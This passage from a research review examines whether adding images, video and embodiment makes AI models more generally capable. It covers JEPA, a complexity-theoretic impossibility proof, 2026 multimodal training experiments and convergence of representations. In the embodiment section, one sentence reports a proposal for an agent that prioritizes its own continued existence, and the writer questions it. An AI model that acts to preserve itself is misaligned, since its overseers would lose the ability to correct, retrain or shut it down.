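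Finally, Spiegel argues that models copy human concepts without acquiring the ability to form their own. People refined their concepts over hundreds of thousands of years, and the training data contain only the results. A person can form and name a lasting concept after seeing a few examples. Models can also pick up patterns from examples in a prompt, but Spiegel argues that this ability weakens as tasks become more complex and less like the training data. Native training on captioned pictures doesn't solve this problem, because the captions use the same human categories. Raw video might help more, since a recording of falling water contains regularities that nobody had to name. But a system can retain a new concept only if it keeps changing after its initial training. Zhang Xiangyu thought this ability mattered most, and no choice of modalities provides it.

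### Whether a general system needs a body

Spiegel would start with an agent that acts, and let the separate handling of images and text develop from there. Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024), researchers at Huawei, set out this position at more length in *A Call for Embodied AI*. They criticize large models as static, because engineers collect the data and train the model, which then cannot revise its beliefs through experience. They propose an agent that perceives, acts, remembers and learns in a loop. It predicts what its senses will register, acts, stores what happened and adjusts its predictions where they were wrong. Nobody would have to match pictures with sounds for such an agent, because it would see and hear a cup break at the same moment.

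Paolo and colleagues cite an experiment with kittens that Held and Hein published in 1963. One kitten moved a carousel by walking, while another rode along and saw practically the same things. Only the active kitten developed normal vision, and Paolo and colleagues conclude that interaction is vital to cognitive development. Yilun Du of Harvard University cites the same experiment in Kataoka and colleagues' white paper, but describes the result more narrowly, as normal "visually guided behavior". On that description, the experiment is good evidence that a robot should learn to see by moving, but it does little to show that a system has to move before it can do algebra.

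The opposing view is that AGI could be purely digital. Some definitions lead almost directly to this view. Hendrycks and colleagues leave motor skill out of their score, and Mollick counts only work that people do with a computer. Paolo and colleagues' definition of embodiment also allows for digital AGI. It includes anything that perceives, influences and learns from its environment, such as a router that senses network traffic and adapts to it. They expect that a future personal assistant built on a language model could be embodied "within a symbolic realm". A programming agent that runs its code, receives an error message and tries again already works in a similar loop, at least during a task. Their argument therefore supports the view that AGI needs feedback from some environment, but needs hands or legs only for tasks that require them.

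An advocate of physical embodiment could answer that software is too orderly an environment. Paolo and colleagues would themselves rely heavily on simulators, and they acknowledge the "reality gap", meaning that systems which excel in simulation may fail outside it. A purely digital agent might face the same gap when asked about a physical problem such as a leaking pipe. Paolo and colleagues also blame false but plausible output on language models having no stake in the truth, and they propose an agent that prioritizes its own continued existence. A digital agent could have that stake too, though it is far from clear that anyone should want to build such an agent.

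### Starting from vision

In a white paper by Kataoka and colleagues from a 2026 workshop on computer vision, Geirhos argues that the method that made language models powerful, large-scale training with a generative objective, will also work for video. A classifier can label an image "cow" by detecting grass, but a model that generates the whole scene must also get the cow, the lighting and the shadows right. Since video includes still images as a special case, a single video model could do many tasks that now require separate systems. He regards Veo 3, his own company's video generator, as a first version of such a model because it performs a range of visual tasks without specific training for them.

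Wu and Wu doubt that a harder objective guarantees understanding. A model could generate a convincing film of a falling cup from how falling cups look, without any internal quantity that corresponds to mass or friction. They leave open whether such quantities would emerge with enough data, which is the same question as in the Othello dispute, but about pixels instead of moves. They prefer to make physical structure an explicit target of learning. A computer program might record which parts an object has and how they connect, while learned vectors capture what is hard to name, such as the exact shape of a leaf.

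Geirhos's route may also be expensive. Zhuang Liu of Princeton University, who calls himself a believer in scaling, suggests that some forms of visual intelligence may require 1,000 or even 10,000 times as much effective computation and data processing as language models do, because video has no ready-made units like words. Ramanan says OpenAI discontinued its video generator Sora, apparently because generation cost too much.

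Today's video models train on clips that people have already collected, cut up and shuffled, and the models stay essentially fixed afterwards. Asano instead wants a system that learns from a continuous stream without labels, detects when something new has happened and selects which parts of itself to update. It would combine perception with a model of space and motion, memories that last for different lengths of time, and an interface for tasks. Language would come last, as a way to question and teach the system after it had learned about depth, motion and containment.

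Asano wants a model that becomes more competent the longer it watches. He says that a bigger transformer and current learning methods obviously won't produce one, though he adds in a footnote that he would be happy to be wrong. In another footnote, he calls scaling up video generators a reasonable bet under a practical definition of the goal. His disagreement with Geirhos, who wants a model that can solve any visual task, is therefore partly about what to aim for. Neither explains how visual competence would turn into skill at mathematics or conversation. The white paper concludes that it may be premature to ask whether visual intelligence has already become a path to general intelligence.

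### LeCun's alternative to predicting tokens

Yann LeCun also wants systems to learn mainly from sensory data, but not by predicting tokens or pixels. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next token because its vocabulary has perhaps 100,000 of them. A 224-by-224 colour picture consists of 150,528 eight-bit numbers, so there are 2^1,204,224 possible pictures. No model can list a probability for every possible next video frame, and most of the differences between frames, such as the exact flicker of the leaves on a tree, don't matter.

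In LeCun's JEPA method, an encoder E turns the visible part of a scene, x, and the hidden or future part, y, into vectors. A predictor P then tries to get from the first vector to the second. In simplified form, training reduces

‖P(E(x)) − E(y)‖²,

the squared distance between the predicted vector and the actual one. The encoder can leave out the leaves. Unfortunately it can also leave out everything: if E produces the same vector for every scene, the distance is zero and the system has learned nothing, so developers have to add a safeguard. LeCun wants such a model for planning. A system could predict the abstract result of several possible actions and choose the one that comes closest to its goal. Paolo and colleagues also put a world model at the centre of planning.

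The counting argument is weaker than it looks, because video generators don't list probabilities for whole frames either. They produce one plausible future at a time, and they have become much better at it. In Kataoka and colleagues' white paper, Ramanan bets that generative models will make methods such as JEPA unnecessary. LeCun could reply with Wu and Wu's example of the falling cup. If a world model is meant to guide action, robot experiments are a better test of the two approaches than picture quality.

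### A proof that human-like AI cannot be learned from data

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that none of these routes is feasible if it depends on learning from human data. They grant that human thought may be a form of computation, so that a program for it exists. Their claim is that finding such a program from examples would take an impossible amount of computation.

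They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data and any learning method, present or future. Dr Ingenia can draw examples from a distribution D, each of which pairs a situation s with something a person might do in it. The task is to find, with a non-negligible chance of success, a program A of limited length that picks human-like behaviour somewhat more often than random guessing would:

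Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n).

B is the set of all behaviours, B_s contains those a person might show in situation s, and n is the length of the situation's description. If 10 out of 1,000 behaviours would be human-like, a random guess succeeds 1 percent of the time. The target is deliberately low, since A only has to beat that rate by a margin ε, which may shrink as n grows, though not too quickly.

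The proof shows that a fast solution to this problem would also solve one that computer scientists already consider intractable. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, restates its ingredients, and the reasoning runs as follows:

1. In the older problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, somebody receives strings of bits, each with a label of 0 or 1. Either some short program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to find out which.
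2. Suppose Dr Ingenia has a fast method. Give it the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. If a perfect short program exists, the method should return a program that beats the coin. If none exists, it cannot. A check on fresh examples reveals which is the case.
4. The method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Since that problem is intractable, no such method exists.

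"Intractable" means, on the usual assumptions, that computing time grows faster than any fixed power of the input's length. If it doubled with every extra bit, a 300-bit input would take about 10^90 steps. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that a system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind, and that current systems are "at best decoys".

Guerzhoy, of the University of Toronto, finds the error in the second step. D begins as the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it becomes any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. A method might learn human behaviour well yet fail completely on the bit strings, which would break the argument. Human behaviour is highly structured; a chess player's moves, for example, obey the rules of chess. The strings might instead come from something like a cryptographic hash function, which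 scrambles its input so thoroughly that no practical method can learn the pattern from examples. Nobody has shown that human behaviour is this hard to learn. Guerzhoy also points out that the same proof, with "AGI" replaced by "recognising the pictures in ImageNet", would show that no network can feasibly learn that task, although networks have done it for years.

A defender of the proof could argue that people can carry out any algorithm, including a scrambling one, so human behaviour does include unlearnable cases. Guerzhoy replies that people have little working memory and do long calculations on paper, and that a record of the intermediate steps may make the calculation easier to learn. He adds that every learning method has inductive biases, which are built-in tendencies that suit some problems better than others. Those of convolutional networks, for example, suit images. He doesn't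 claim that suitable biases for AGI exist, or that he has proved human behaviour to be learnable.

A sound version of the proof would also apply to multimodal AI, because the description of a situation could include sights and sounds. Adding modalities would therefore not avoid the proof's conclusion. But the proof would not rule out AGI under some definitions. A system might meet the one in OpenAI's Charter, for instance, without behaving like a person.

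Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defend the stronger conclusion that AGI is mathematically impossible. They argue that human beings are complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture. They also argue that intelligent behaviour takes place in open-ended, non-ergodic environments, which means roughly that even a very long record of the past may be a poor guide to what can happen next. The weak point is the inference that AGI is impossible because no adequate model is. People get by in the same unpredictable world without an exact model of it or of each other, and a machine would only need to cope about as well.

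## Training experiments: what images and video add to a model

In 2026 several groups trained models on different mixtures of data to test the claim that learning from several modalities makes a system more capable in general. They found that training on pictures makes very little difference to how well a model predicts ordinary text, although it may help with spatial problems described in words. Training on text helps a model with pictures much more than the reverse.

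### What a fair comparison requires

General-Level, a rating scheme for finished multimodal models, uses their scores as evidence of synergy, but those models also differ in training text, size and later training. Late fusion, which adds images to a model already trained on text, can't isolate the effect of images either, because nobody can tell what the model learned from them and what it had already learned from text. For that reason, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained every model in *Beyond Language Modeling* from scratch and varied the data mixture.

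A researcher who does this still has to decide what to keep the same. Suppose a text-only model trains on 100 billion tokens. For the comparison model, the researcher could replace 30 billion of them with image tokens, but then any benefit from the images has to offset the loss of text. Adding 30 billion image tokens to the same text avoids that loss, but the model then trains for longer. Captions are also text, so a model might improve or get worse because of them and not the pictures. One remedy is to keep the captions and blank out the pictures. The 2026 studies differ on these choices, which explains some of their disagreements.

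Most of them measure language ability by perplexity, which expresses how uncertain a model is about the next token in a text it hasn't seen. For a text of n tokens,

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)),

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/256 and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between four equally likely tokens. Lower is better. The logarithm of the perplexity, here about 1.39, is the loss that training reduces.

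A scaling law describes how the loss falls as developers spend more computation. A common form is

L(C) = E + (K / C)^β,

where C is the number of arithmetic operations in training, roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. E is a floor that more computation cannot lower, and K and β come from fitting the curve to many training runs. If β is 0.2, ten times as much computation removes about 37 percent of the loss above the floor. With such a curve for each mixture of data, researchers can calculate how much more computation one mixture needs to reach the same loss as another.

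### Half a trillion tokens of text, with and without pictures

Tong and colleagues, including Yann LeCun as a senior author, trained a transformer that uses 1.5 billion parameters for each token. It learned to predict the next text token and to recover each image after the researchers mixed the image's vectors with random noise. Their baseline model received 520 billion tokens of web text. The other models received the same amount of text plus about 520 billion multimodal tokens.

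Adding raw video without captions gave slightly better perplexity on unseen web text than the text-only baseline. Adding captioned pictures from the web gave the worst perplexity of any mixture. A broad mixture of video, captioned pictures and recordings that pair camera views with movements was slightly worse than text alone. On a second collection of text, less like the training data, all the multimodal models did worse relative to the baseline than they had on the first.

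Tong and colleagues suspect that the captions caused the harm, since video added images without doing the same damage. They measured how far three sets of captions were from ordinary web text by comparing the directions of their average vectors, where 0 means no difference. Captions from the web scored 0.196, those from a stock-photo collection 0.215 and machine-written ones 0.286, and perplexity was worse with the more distant sets. Three sets are too few to establish a trend, but the explanation is plausible, because part of the training goes to phrases like "red vintage bicycle, side view", a kind of writing that the test doesn't contain.

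All these effects are much smaller than the effect of an ordinary design change. At a budget of 10^21 operations, the multimodal version of a standard network reached a perplexity of 13.3 on web text, against 13.6 for the text-only version. The researchers also tried a mixture of experts, a design that uses only a few of its many small sub-networks for each token. With that design, the text-only version did better, at 12.0 against 12.3. Changing the design lowered the text-only model's perplexity by 1.6, while adding pictures changed perplexity by 0.3 in either design.

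The benefit of text for visual tasks was much clearer. Adding text while keeping the amount of visual data fixed consistently improved the images the model produced. Part of the reason is that the image tests consist of written requests, which a better language model follows more accurately. But text also helped with questions about pictures. A model trained on 20 billion tokens of such questions and 80 billion tokens of text, video or captioned pictures did better than one trained on 100 billion tokens of the questions alone.

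They found something similar when the model had to predict what a robot's camera would see after a given movement. Replacing half of 100 billion tokens of navigation data with other data improved the model's planned routes, and plain video improved them most. In another test with 200 billion tokens, navigation data needed to make up only about 1 percent of the mixture. This is good evidence that varied training produces skills that carry over to a new task. But the task was visual, so the results don't show that pictures make a model better at law or algebra.

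Pictures also need a different balance between data and model size. For a standard network, Tong and colleagues estimated that the best number of parameters N and tokens D for a given amount of computation C grow as follows:

- language: N ∝ C^0.47 and D ∝ C^0.53, so D ∝ N^1.13
- vision: N ∝ C^0.37 and D ∝ C^0.63, so D ∝ N^1.70

The ideal ratio of visual to text data therefore grows as N^0.57, where N is the number of parameters. Compared with a model of 1 billion parameters, one of 100 billion would need about 14 times as much visual data for each token of text, and one of a trillion about 51 times as much. A developer would have to train the model on too little visual data or on more text than it needs. With the mixture of experts, the exponents for data were 0.59 and 0.64, and the same calculation gives a factor of about 10 at a trillion parameters. Both figures are extrapolated far beyond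 the models the researchers trained, but they suggest that adding vision to a very large model may take more training than small experiments imply.

### The price of pictures in computation

*Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a different method to measure how images affect a model. The team, from the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Tencent, trained models of six sizes that used between 71 million and 3 billion parameters for each token. Every model received 250 billion tokens of text, and some also received 25, 50 or 75 billion multimodal tokens from captioned pictures and illustrated web pages. The team gave the models simple image patches, whereas Tong and colleagues passed images through an encoder already trained on captioned pictures. They also trained the models to predict only text, so the models could use pictures to predict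 words but never learned to produce pictures.

Average scores on 16 text benchmarks barely changed. The largest model's average rose from 44.8 percent with no multimodal data to 46.0 percent with the most, while the smallest model's fell from 22.8 to 22.3 percent.

The researchers then used scaling laws to calculate what it would cost to match the loss of a text-only model. Let C₀ be the computation for the text-only run and r the number of multimodal tokens per text token. If the developer keeps the same model and text and adds the multimodal tokens, the total rises to (1 + r)C₀. At r = 0.3 that is 30 percent more. But the mixed model turns out to need slightly less computation on text to reach the same text loss, by a factor Γ that the researchers estimated at 0.899. The total it needs is therefore

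(1 + r) Γ C₀ = 1.3 × 0.899 × C₀ ≈ 1.169 C₀,

or 16.9 percent more than text alone. The table divides this cost into its parts, with the text-only run as 1.

| Multimodal tokens per text token | Computation on text | Computation on multimodal data | Total needed to match the text-only loss | Total if the developer simply adds the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.952 | 0.095 | 1.047 | 1.1 |
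| 0.2 | 0.915 | 0.183 | 1.098 | 1.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.899 | 0.270 | 1.169 | 1.3 |

At a ratio of 0.3, the multimodal data saves about 10 percent of the computation on text, but processing it adds 27 percent. Someone who cares only about text and has plenty of it would do better to leave the multimodal data out, but the extra computation is modest for someone who wants a model that can process images. The additional savings also shrink as the ratio rises. Going from 0 to 0.1 saves 4.8 percent, while going from 0.2 to 0.3 saves only 1.6 percent more. The rule also assumes that the developer can choose the best model size for each computation budget, so a model of fixed size might not recover the loss.

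### Mazes described in words

Wu and colleagues did find one gain that looks like cross-modal transfer. SpatialEval includes questions about mazes and maps that the model has to answer from text alone, and the largest model's accuracy on them rose from 35.95 to 41.43 percent with the full amount of multimodal data. The researchers conclude that the model learned spatial structure from pictures and applied it to words, and that this advantage grows with model size. Their results by size are less regular than that:

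| Parameters used per token | Text only | With 75 billion multimodal tokens | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 million | 28.24 | 27.94 | −0.30 |
| 128 million | 27.89 | 30.17 | +2.28 |
| 340 million | 26.40 | 32.39 | +5.99 |
| 590 million | 29.87 | 38.93 | +9.06 |
| 874 million | 32.65 | 33.07 | +0.42 |
| 3 billion | 35.95 | 41.43 | +5.48 |

The gain is largest in a middle-sized model and almost disappears in the next size up. Scores also varied a lot during training. The text-only version of the largest model scored 40.28 percent shortly before training ended, then dropped more than four points over the last 25 billion tokens. A comparison at that earlier point would have shown a smaller gain. The multimodal model gained 5.55 points on MBPP+, a coding benchmark, slightly more than on the spatial questions, though there is little reason to expect photographs to improve programming. It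 lost 4.13 points on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks. Differences of about five points on a single benchmark may therefore be partly due to chance.

The multimodal models had also received more text, in captions and on illustrated pages. In a follow-up, *More Than Seeing*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) removed this difference by training pairs of models on identical text in the same order. For one model in each pair, they replaced every image patch with the same blank vector, so any difference between the two models had to come from what the pictures showed.

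Pictures made almost no difference for ordinary text. The loss without them ranged from 0.095 percent lower to 0.128 percent higher than with them, and averaged practically the same. Under the first study's compute rule, multimodal data saves about 10 percent of the computation on text. Since a model with blanked-out pictures does equally well on text, that saving probably comes from the additional text. Ilya Sutskever spoke of an exchange rate between text and images, and in this experiment the value of an image for predicting ordinary text was close to zero.

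Training on pictures did help with some spatial problems described in words. In the largest model, the gains lasted longest in locating things, finding a route and planning a series of moves. They were less consistent in geometry, physical common sense and the relative positions of objects. This is the best evidence so far for the training reading, because both models had the same text. It supports a narrow version, in which a system trained on images of rooms and streets keeps better track of a layout described in words. The two models' average scores on 15 benchmarks of general language ability were nearly equal.

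*More Than Seeing* also found that models trained in larger runs get more from pictures when predicting the accompanying text. Blanking out the pictures raised the loss on that text by 3.35 percent at the smallest budget and by 8.09 percent at the largest. This is progress in perception, which matters to the component reading, but it is different from reasoning better when there is no picture.

### Why plain colours helped a language model

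Unlike the previous two studies, *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), by researchers at Meta and Oxford, varied how difficult the pictures were. Each model trained on 50 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion visual tokens, mostly without captions. The visual data ranged from a single solid colour, patterns and random noise to pictures of printed text, video clips and natural photographs. The researchers compared each model's perplexity with that of a model trained on the text alone.

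Solid colours lowered perplexity by 0.211 and random noise lowered it by 0.183, while video raised it by 0.052 and natural photographs raised it by 0.075. Similarly, a language made of single repeated letters helped image generation more than real English did.

The researchers attribute this to two opposing forces, synergy between the modalities and competition for capacity. A network has a fixed number of weights, and training adjusts them to reduce the loss on text and images together. If a change improves the network's pictures of fur but makes it worse at choosing verbs, the resulting weights are a compromise between the two. A solid colour takes very little capacity to learn, so performance on text barely suffers. Natural photographs need much more, and on this account competition then outweighs synergy.

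To see where text and images compete, they changed which parts of the network the two shared. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which passes information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. When text and images shared everything, even solid colours made perplexity worse, by 0.272. With separate feed-forward parts, perplexity improved by 0.211, and with separate attention as well, the improvement fell to 0.045. When they separated all the main parts, the result was practically the same as training on text alone. The measured interference therefore depends on the network's design as well as the data. Tong and colleagues also used separate feed-forward parts by default, which probably helps explain why they found so little harm.

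The gain from solid colours makes it harder to take lower perplexity as a sign that vision has taught a model about the world. A picture of one colour contains only three numbers and conveys no facts about cups, streets or falling objects. The changes to the network show that shared attention is important to the effect, but they don't explain it. Perhaps the second task merely steadies training. Whatever the cause, some of what researchers call synergy may have nothing to do with the reasons people expected vision to help.

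### Transfer one concept at a time

The same study used artificial scenes of coloured shapes to trace particular concepts. In one experiment, the researchers removed yellow from all the examples that taught a model to draw, but left it in the captions and questions that taught the model to describe pictures. When asked to draw something yellow, the model did no better than one that had never encountered yellow in either task. The same was true of shapes, and of the reverse experiment, in which the model had been trained to draw a colour or shape but never to describe it.

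The results differed for the more abstract concepts of size, number and relative position. A model that had learned these only by describing pictures could use some of this knowledge when drawing. Learning to draw them barely helped a model describe them, apart from a slight benefit in counting. But when the researchers later trained the models to describe a missing colour or shape, those that had already drawn it learned considerably faster, so drawing had taught them something useful that the first test could not detect.

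These results suggest that a model can't automatically use a concept learned through one kind of task in every other kind. They also show that a test immediately after training may miss transfer that appears with a little practice. However, the scenes were simple, each concept had only 100 test prompts, and another AI model judged whether the drawings were correct.

### Captions, complexity or chance

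The studies agree that language helps vision more than vision helps language, but they disagree about why multimodal data sometimes makes a language model worse. Tong and colleagues blame the captions and argue that vision is not the main problem. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* also found slightly worse language scores after training on captioned pictures and gives the same explanation. But natural photographs also made the language model worse in an experiment with hardly any captions, and the paper attributes this to the complexity of the images.

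*Loop Before You Leap* (2026) tested the caption explanation in small models trained on limited text. One model learned from captioned pictures, and a control model received the same words without the pictures. Adding the pictures raised the average score by 1.85 points on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. A model trained on the original text, also without pictures, scored 5.71 points above the control. The change in the text therefore seems to have lowered the score, and the pictures may have made up a little of the loss. The multimodal models led early in training, but the text-only models later overtook them, which gives little support to the hope that pictures will help most where text is scarce.

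The disagreement over video is harder to resolve. Video slightly helped language in Tong and colleagues' experiment and slightly hurt it in *Towards Physics*. Differences in the data may explain this, because Tong and colleagues used raw video and about ten times as much data overall, while *Towards Physics* used clips from a collection of instructional videos with text. The difference might also be chance. Perplexities in the trillion-token runs of *Towards Physics* lie between about 15 and 19, so a change of 0.052 is roughly 0.3 percent. *Towards Physics* also used the same random seed, the number that fixes a model's initial weights and the order of its data, for every run, so it couldn't measure how much the result varies between seeds. *Loop Before You Leap* repeated its comparison with three seeds, and the benefit of pictures was 2.23, 0.28 and 3.04 points. With so much variation, the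 study could not rule out that pictures had no effect or did some harm.

It is safer to conclude that a well-designed model can learn to see with little loss of language ability. This supports the component reading, because a general system needs both abilities. It gives much weaker support to the training reading, which requires a gain.

### Visual ability learned from text

If language helps vision this much, a model might acquire much of its visual ability before it receives any images. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 13 billion parameters on text alone. They then connected each model to a ready-made image encoder and trained it comparatively briefly on a million captioned pictures, followed by 3.5 million instruction examples, just over half of which included images. Every model received the same visual training, so the researchers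 could use differences in scores on 16 visual benchmarks to infer what the earlier text had contributed.

In one experiment, researchers trained 16 models, each on 30 billion tokens from a single kind of text. The models that did best on tasks such as counting objects and judging spatial arrangements had learned from code, mathematics or academic writing, or from texts on art and food, which describe how things look. A small amount of visual description was important, but adding more soon stopped helping, while adding more reasoning text continued to help. The researchers conclude that a model learns a general reasoning skill from text and can apply it to images. The ability to recognise what is in an image came from a broader range of text and depended more on the encoder and the later visual training.

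This finding runs against the view Sutskever stated in 2021, that training on images would make models smarter. In these experiments, training on code made models better with images. The finding also helps explain why late fusion works with so few examples, since much of answering a visual question is reasoning that the language model can already do. The models did not learn to see from text alone, though, because the image encoder had been trained on captioned pictures. Han and colleagues also found that models can answer some visual questions from the wording alone, so a good score on a benchmark of such questions may reflect language more than vision.

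Learning from text first can weaken a model's vision, however. *Towards Physics* trained models on a trillion tokens in total but delayed images by up to 800 billion. The longer the delay, the worse the models did on nearly all the visual tests, while the benefit to language soon levelled off. Models that had trained longer on text also attended less to images when answering questions about them, which the researchers call "vision laziness". This supports Shukor and colleagues' concern that separate training leaves lasting biases. The results favour native training if the goal is good vision, but they don't show that vision improves a model's other abilities.

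### What small models and average loss can miss

The largest models in *Towards Physics* had 13.5 billion parameters, of which they used 1.5 billion for each token, and trained on 2 trillion tokens. Models that saw images from the start scored 52.9 percent on language tests and 41.4 percent on visual ones, compared with 51.8 and 40.7 percent when images were introduced 60 percent of the way through training. A mixture with 70 percent text did better still on both, but it contained 40 percent more text than the mixture it was compared with. The results are useful to a developer who has already decided to build a multimodal model, but because the researchers trained no text-only model at this size, they cannot show whether such a model gains general ability from images.

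Much larger models might behave differently. Their extra capacity could reduce the competition between modalities, and *Towards Physics* suggests that a model with more than a trillion parameters might even use image generation to simulate physical situations it has to reason about. This is speculation, but experiments on small models can't rule it out. These studies also provide little evidence about sound, which might contribute something that pictures don't.

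A real gain may also not show up in the average loss. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on knowing how objects fit together in space, and pictures reduce the loss on those tokens by 10 percent. If the loss on those tokens was average to begin with, the overall average falls by only 0.01 percent. That is too little to notice in *More Than Seeing*, where the difference between paired models varied by about 0.1 percent either way. The paper's spatial tests did show gains that were not visible in the average loss, and similar gains could exist in areas that nobody has tested.

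These experiments also stop earlier than commercial development does. Wu and colleagues tested models straight after their initial training, and the three studies from Meta added only a round of training on visual instructions before the visual tests. Developers normally then train a model to follow instructions and, by reinforcement learning, to solve long problems. This later training might make a small advantage in spatial reasoning useful, or the advantage might disappear once both models have practised the same puzzles. A more direct test would be to take a matched pair of models, one trained with pictures and one with the pictures blanked out, give both the same later training, and compare them on long tasks that contain no images.

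## Tests of finished models: what they represent and how they combine text, images and sound

Outsiders can examine a finished commercial model, but they cannot retrain it with the images left out to see what changes. Some researchers compare the vectors inside different models to find out whether a network trained on images and one trained on text represent the world in the same way. Others give a model problems that combine text, images and sound, and look at where it fails.

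### Do vision and language models draw the same map?

Nobody can compare the vectors of two models number by number. One model may describe a picture with 768 numbers while another describes its caption with 4,096, and the fifth number in one has nothing to do with the fifth in the other. But researchers can check whether both models place the same things close together. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, did this with captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each pair i, they found the k pictures that a vision model placed nearest to the picture and the k captions that a language model placed nearest to the caption. They then counted how many pairs appeared on both lists:

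s_i = |N_image(i) ∩ N_text(i)| / k.

The alignment of the two models is the average of s_i over all pairs. For example, with k set at 10, a photograph of a steam train scores 0.3 if three of the ten pictures nearest to it belong to the ten captions nearest to its own. Two models that agreed completely would score 1. The collection had 1,024 pairs, so two unrelated models would score 10/1,023, or just under 0.01.

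The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its neighbourhoods matched those of the vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks also resembled one another more. From these trends, Huh and colleagues at MIT inferred that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality", an idea they named after Plato. The best match between language and vision scored only about 0.16, which is sixteen times the chance level but still leaves more than eight in ten neighbours different. The team left open whether this gap was noise or a real difference.

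Their argument for convergence starts with how often things occur together. The pointwise mutual information of two events a and b is

PMI(a, b) = ln [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))].

If rain and umbrellas are each present in 10 percent of moments, chance would put them together in 1 percent. If they actually appear together in 3 percent, their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is ln 3, or about 1.1. If every event had exactly one photograph and one sentence, counting photographs would give the same PMI as counting sentences. Huh and colleagues show that an idealised learner, trained to distinguish observations that occurred close together from random pairs, learns vectors whose similarities equal these PMIs, apart from a constant. Under these conditions, a model of pictures and a model of text would therefore learn the same similarities.

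Research on colour gives some support to this. Sutskever had remarked that language models place purple closer to blue than to red. Huh and colleagues reproduced a finding that the distances between colours in language models resemble those that people perceive. They then derived a similar layout from the colours that occur together in photographs.

The researchers acknowledge that the condition of one picture and one sentence per event rarely holds. They doubt that language can fully describe the experience of a total solar eclipse, and no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". They expect two models to align only as far as their inputs share information, and they found that longer captions raised the alignment score.

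The hypothesis can support either side of the argument over whether text alone is enough. Huh and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants the best language model should also train it on images. But if every modality leads to the same representation, text alone would lead there too, and images would only reduce the amount of data needed. The paired training runs with blanked-out pictures don't fit either version very well, because at that scale the pictures barely helped with ordinary text.

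### What remains when the measurement improves

Similarity scores between models can rise for reasons unrelated to the world. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two such reasons, width and depth. A wider model uses more numbers per vector, and with thousands of numbers and only about a thousand examples, some patterns will match by chance. For several common measures, this chance score grows roughly with the width divided by the number of examples. Deeper models can score higher because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so more layers give more chances of a lucky match. A 12-layer vision model forms 288 layer pairs with a 24-layer language model and 960 with an 80-layer one.

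To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that each picture was paired with a random one. They repeated the whole comparison many times, including the search for the best layers, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. Most of the apparent convergence in overall layout then disappeared. Models still agreed on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours were. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) draws a related distinction, arguing that models come to share structure rather than geometry.

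The surviving agreement about neighbours may be cruder than it sounds. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Back into Plato's Cave* that in a collection of 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be just another vehicle, because the collection contains nothing closer. In a bigger collection, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption that names the same model of car. Both choices are reasonable, but they differ. With ten neighbours, agreement between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 in the small collection to 0.008 in one of 15 million pairs. Pairs of models trained on the same modality still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in collections of a million and 15 million, so the size of the collection alone doesn't explain the drop.

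Agreement stayed about the same as the collection grew when the number of neighbours was kept at 1 percent of the total. In 15 million pairs, that is 150,000 neighbours. A test with that many can show whether both models put cars near other cars, but not whether they agree on which cars. The original test also used about 1 percent, with 10 neighbours out of 1,024. Koepke and colleagues therefore think that the agreement Gröger and colleagues found to be local is the same coarse overlap.

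They also checked the prediction that better language models would align better with vision. Among 55 language models, the newer ones did not continue the trend on four tests of knowledge and reasoning. A line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' alignment worse than guessing the newer models' average. The trend partly continued on two tests closer to ordinary text prediction. However, they used the same vision model throughout, which may have limited how high the alignment scores could go.

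Vision and language models may differ partly because captions leave too much out. Koepke and colleagues tested this with machine-written descriptions of up to 500 words. Richer captions helped, but the gains stopped somewhere between 100 and 250 words. Once the gains had stopped, they ranked all pairs of items by distance in each model and correlated the rankings. Agreement between vision and language models was only 51 to 58 percent of that between two vision models. The researchers conclude that the two kinds of model organise fine detail differently, each in its own consistent way. Agreement among items of a single category was higher, at 77 to 85 percent of the vision models' level, which fits this conclusion less well. Even 500 words cannot record the texture of every surface, so missing information could still explain some of the gap.

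*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) defends the hypothesis by proving that models trained separately on different modalities will learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if both modalities show the same world and the training pairs in each relate the same states of that world. Captions and photographs on the web may not meet these conditions. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that a match between vectors may be a spurious correlation, and recommends looking at what a representation does in a task.

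The most useful result for the question of AGI is that a model trained only on text acquires a rough map of the visible world, with cars near cars and birds near birds. This weakens the idea that such a model has no connection to the world. The map lacks much of the detail that vision models agree on, which gives developers a reason to add images. Neither finding shows how well a model uses its map. Koepke and colleagues cite work in which two systems behaved alike although their internal representations didn't match.

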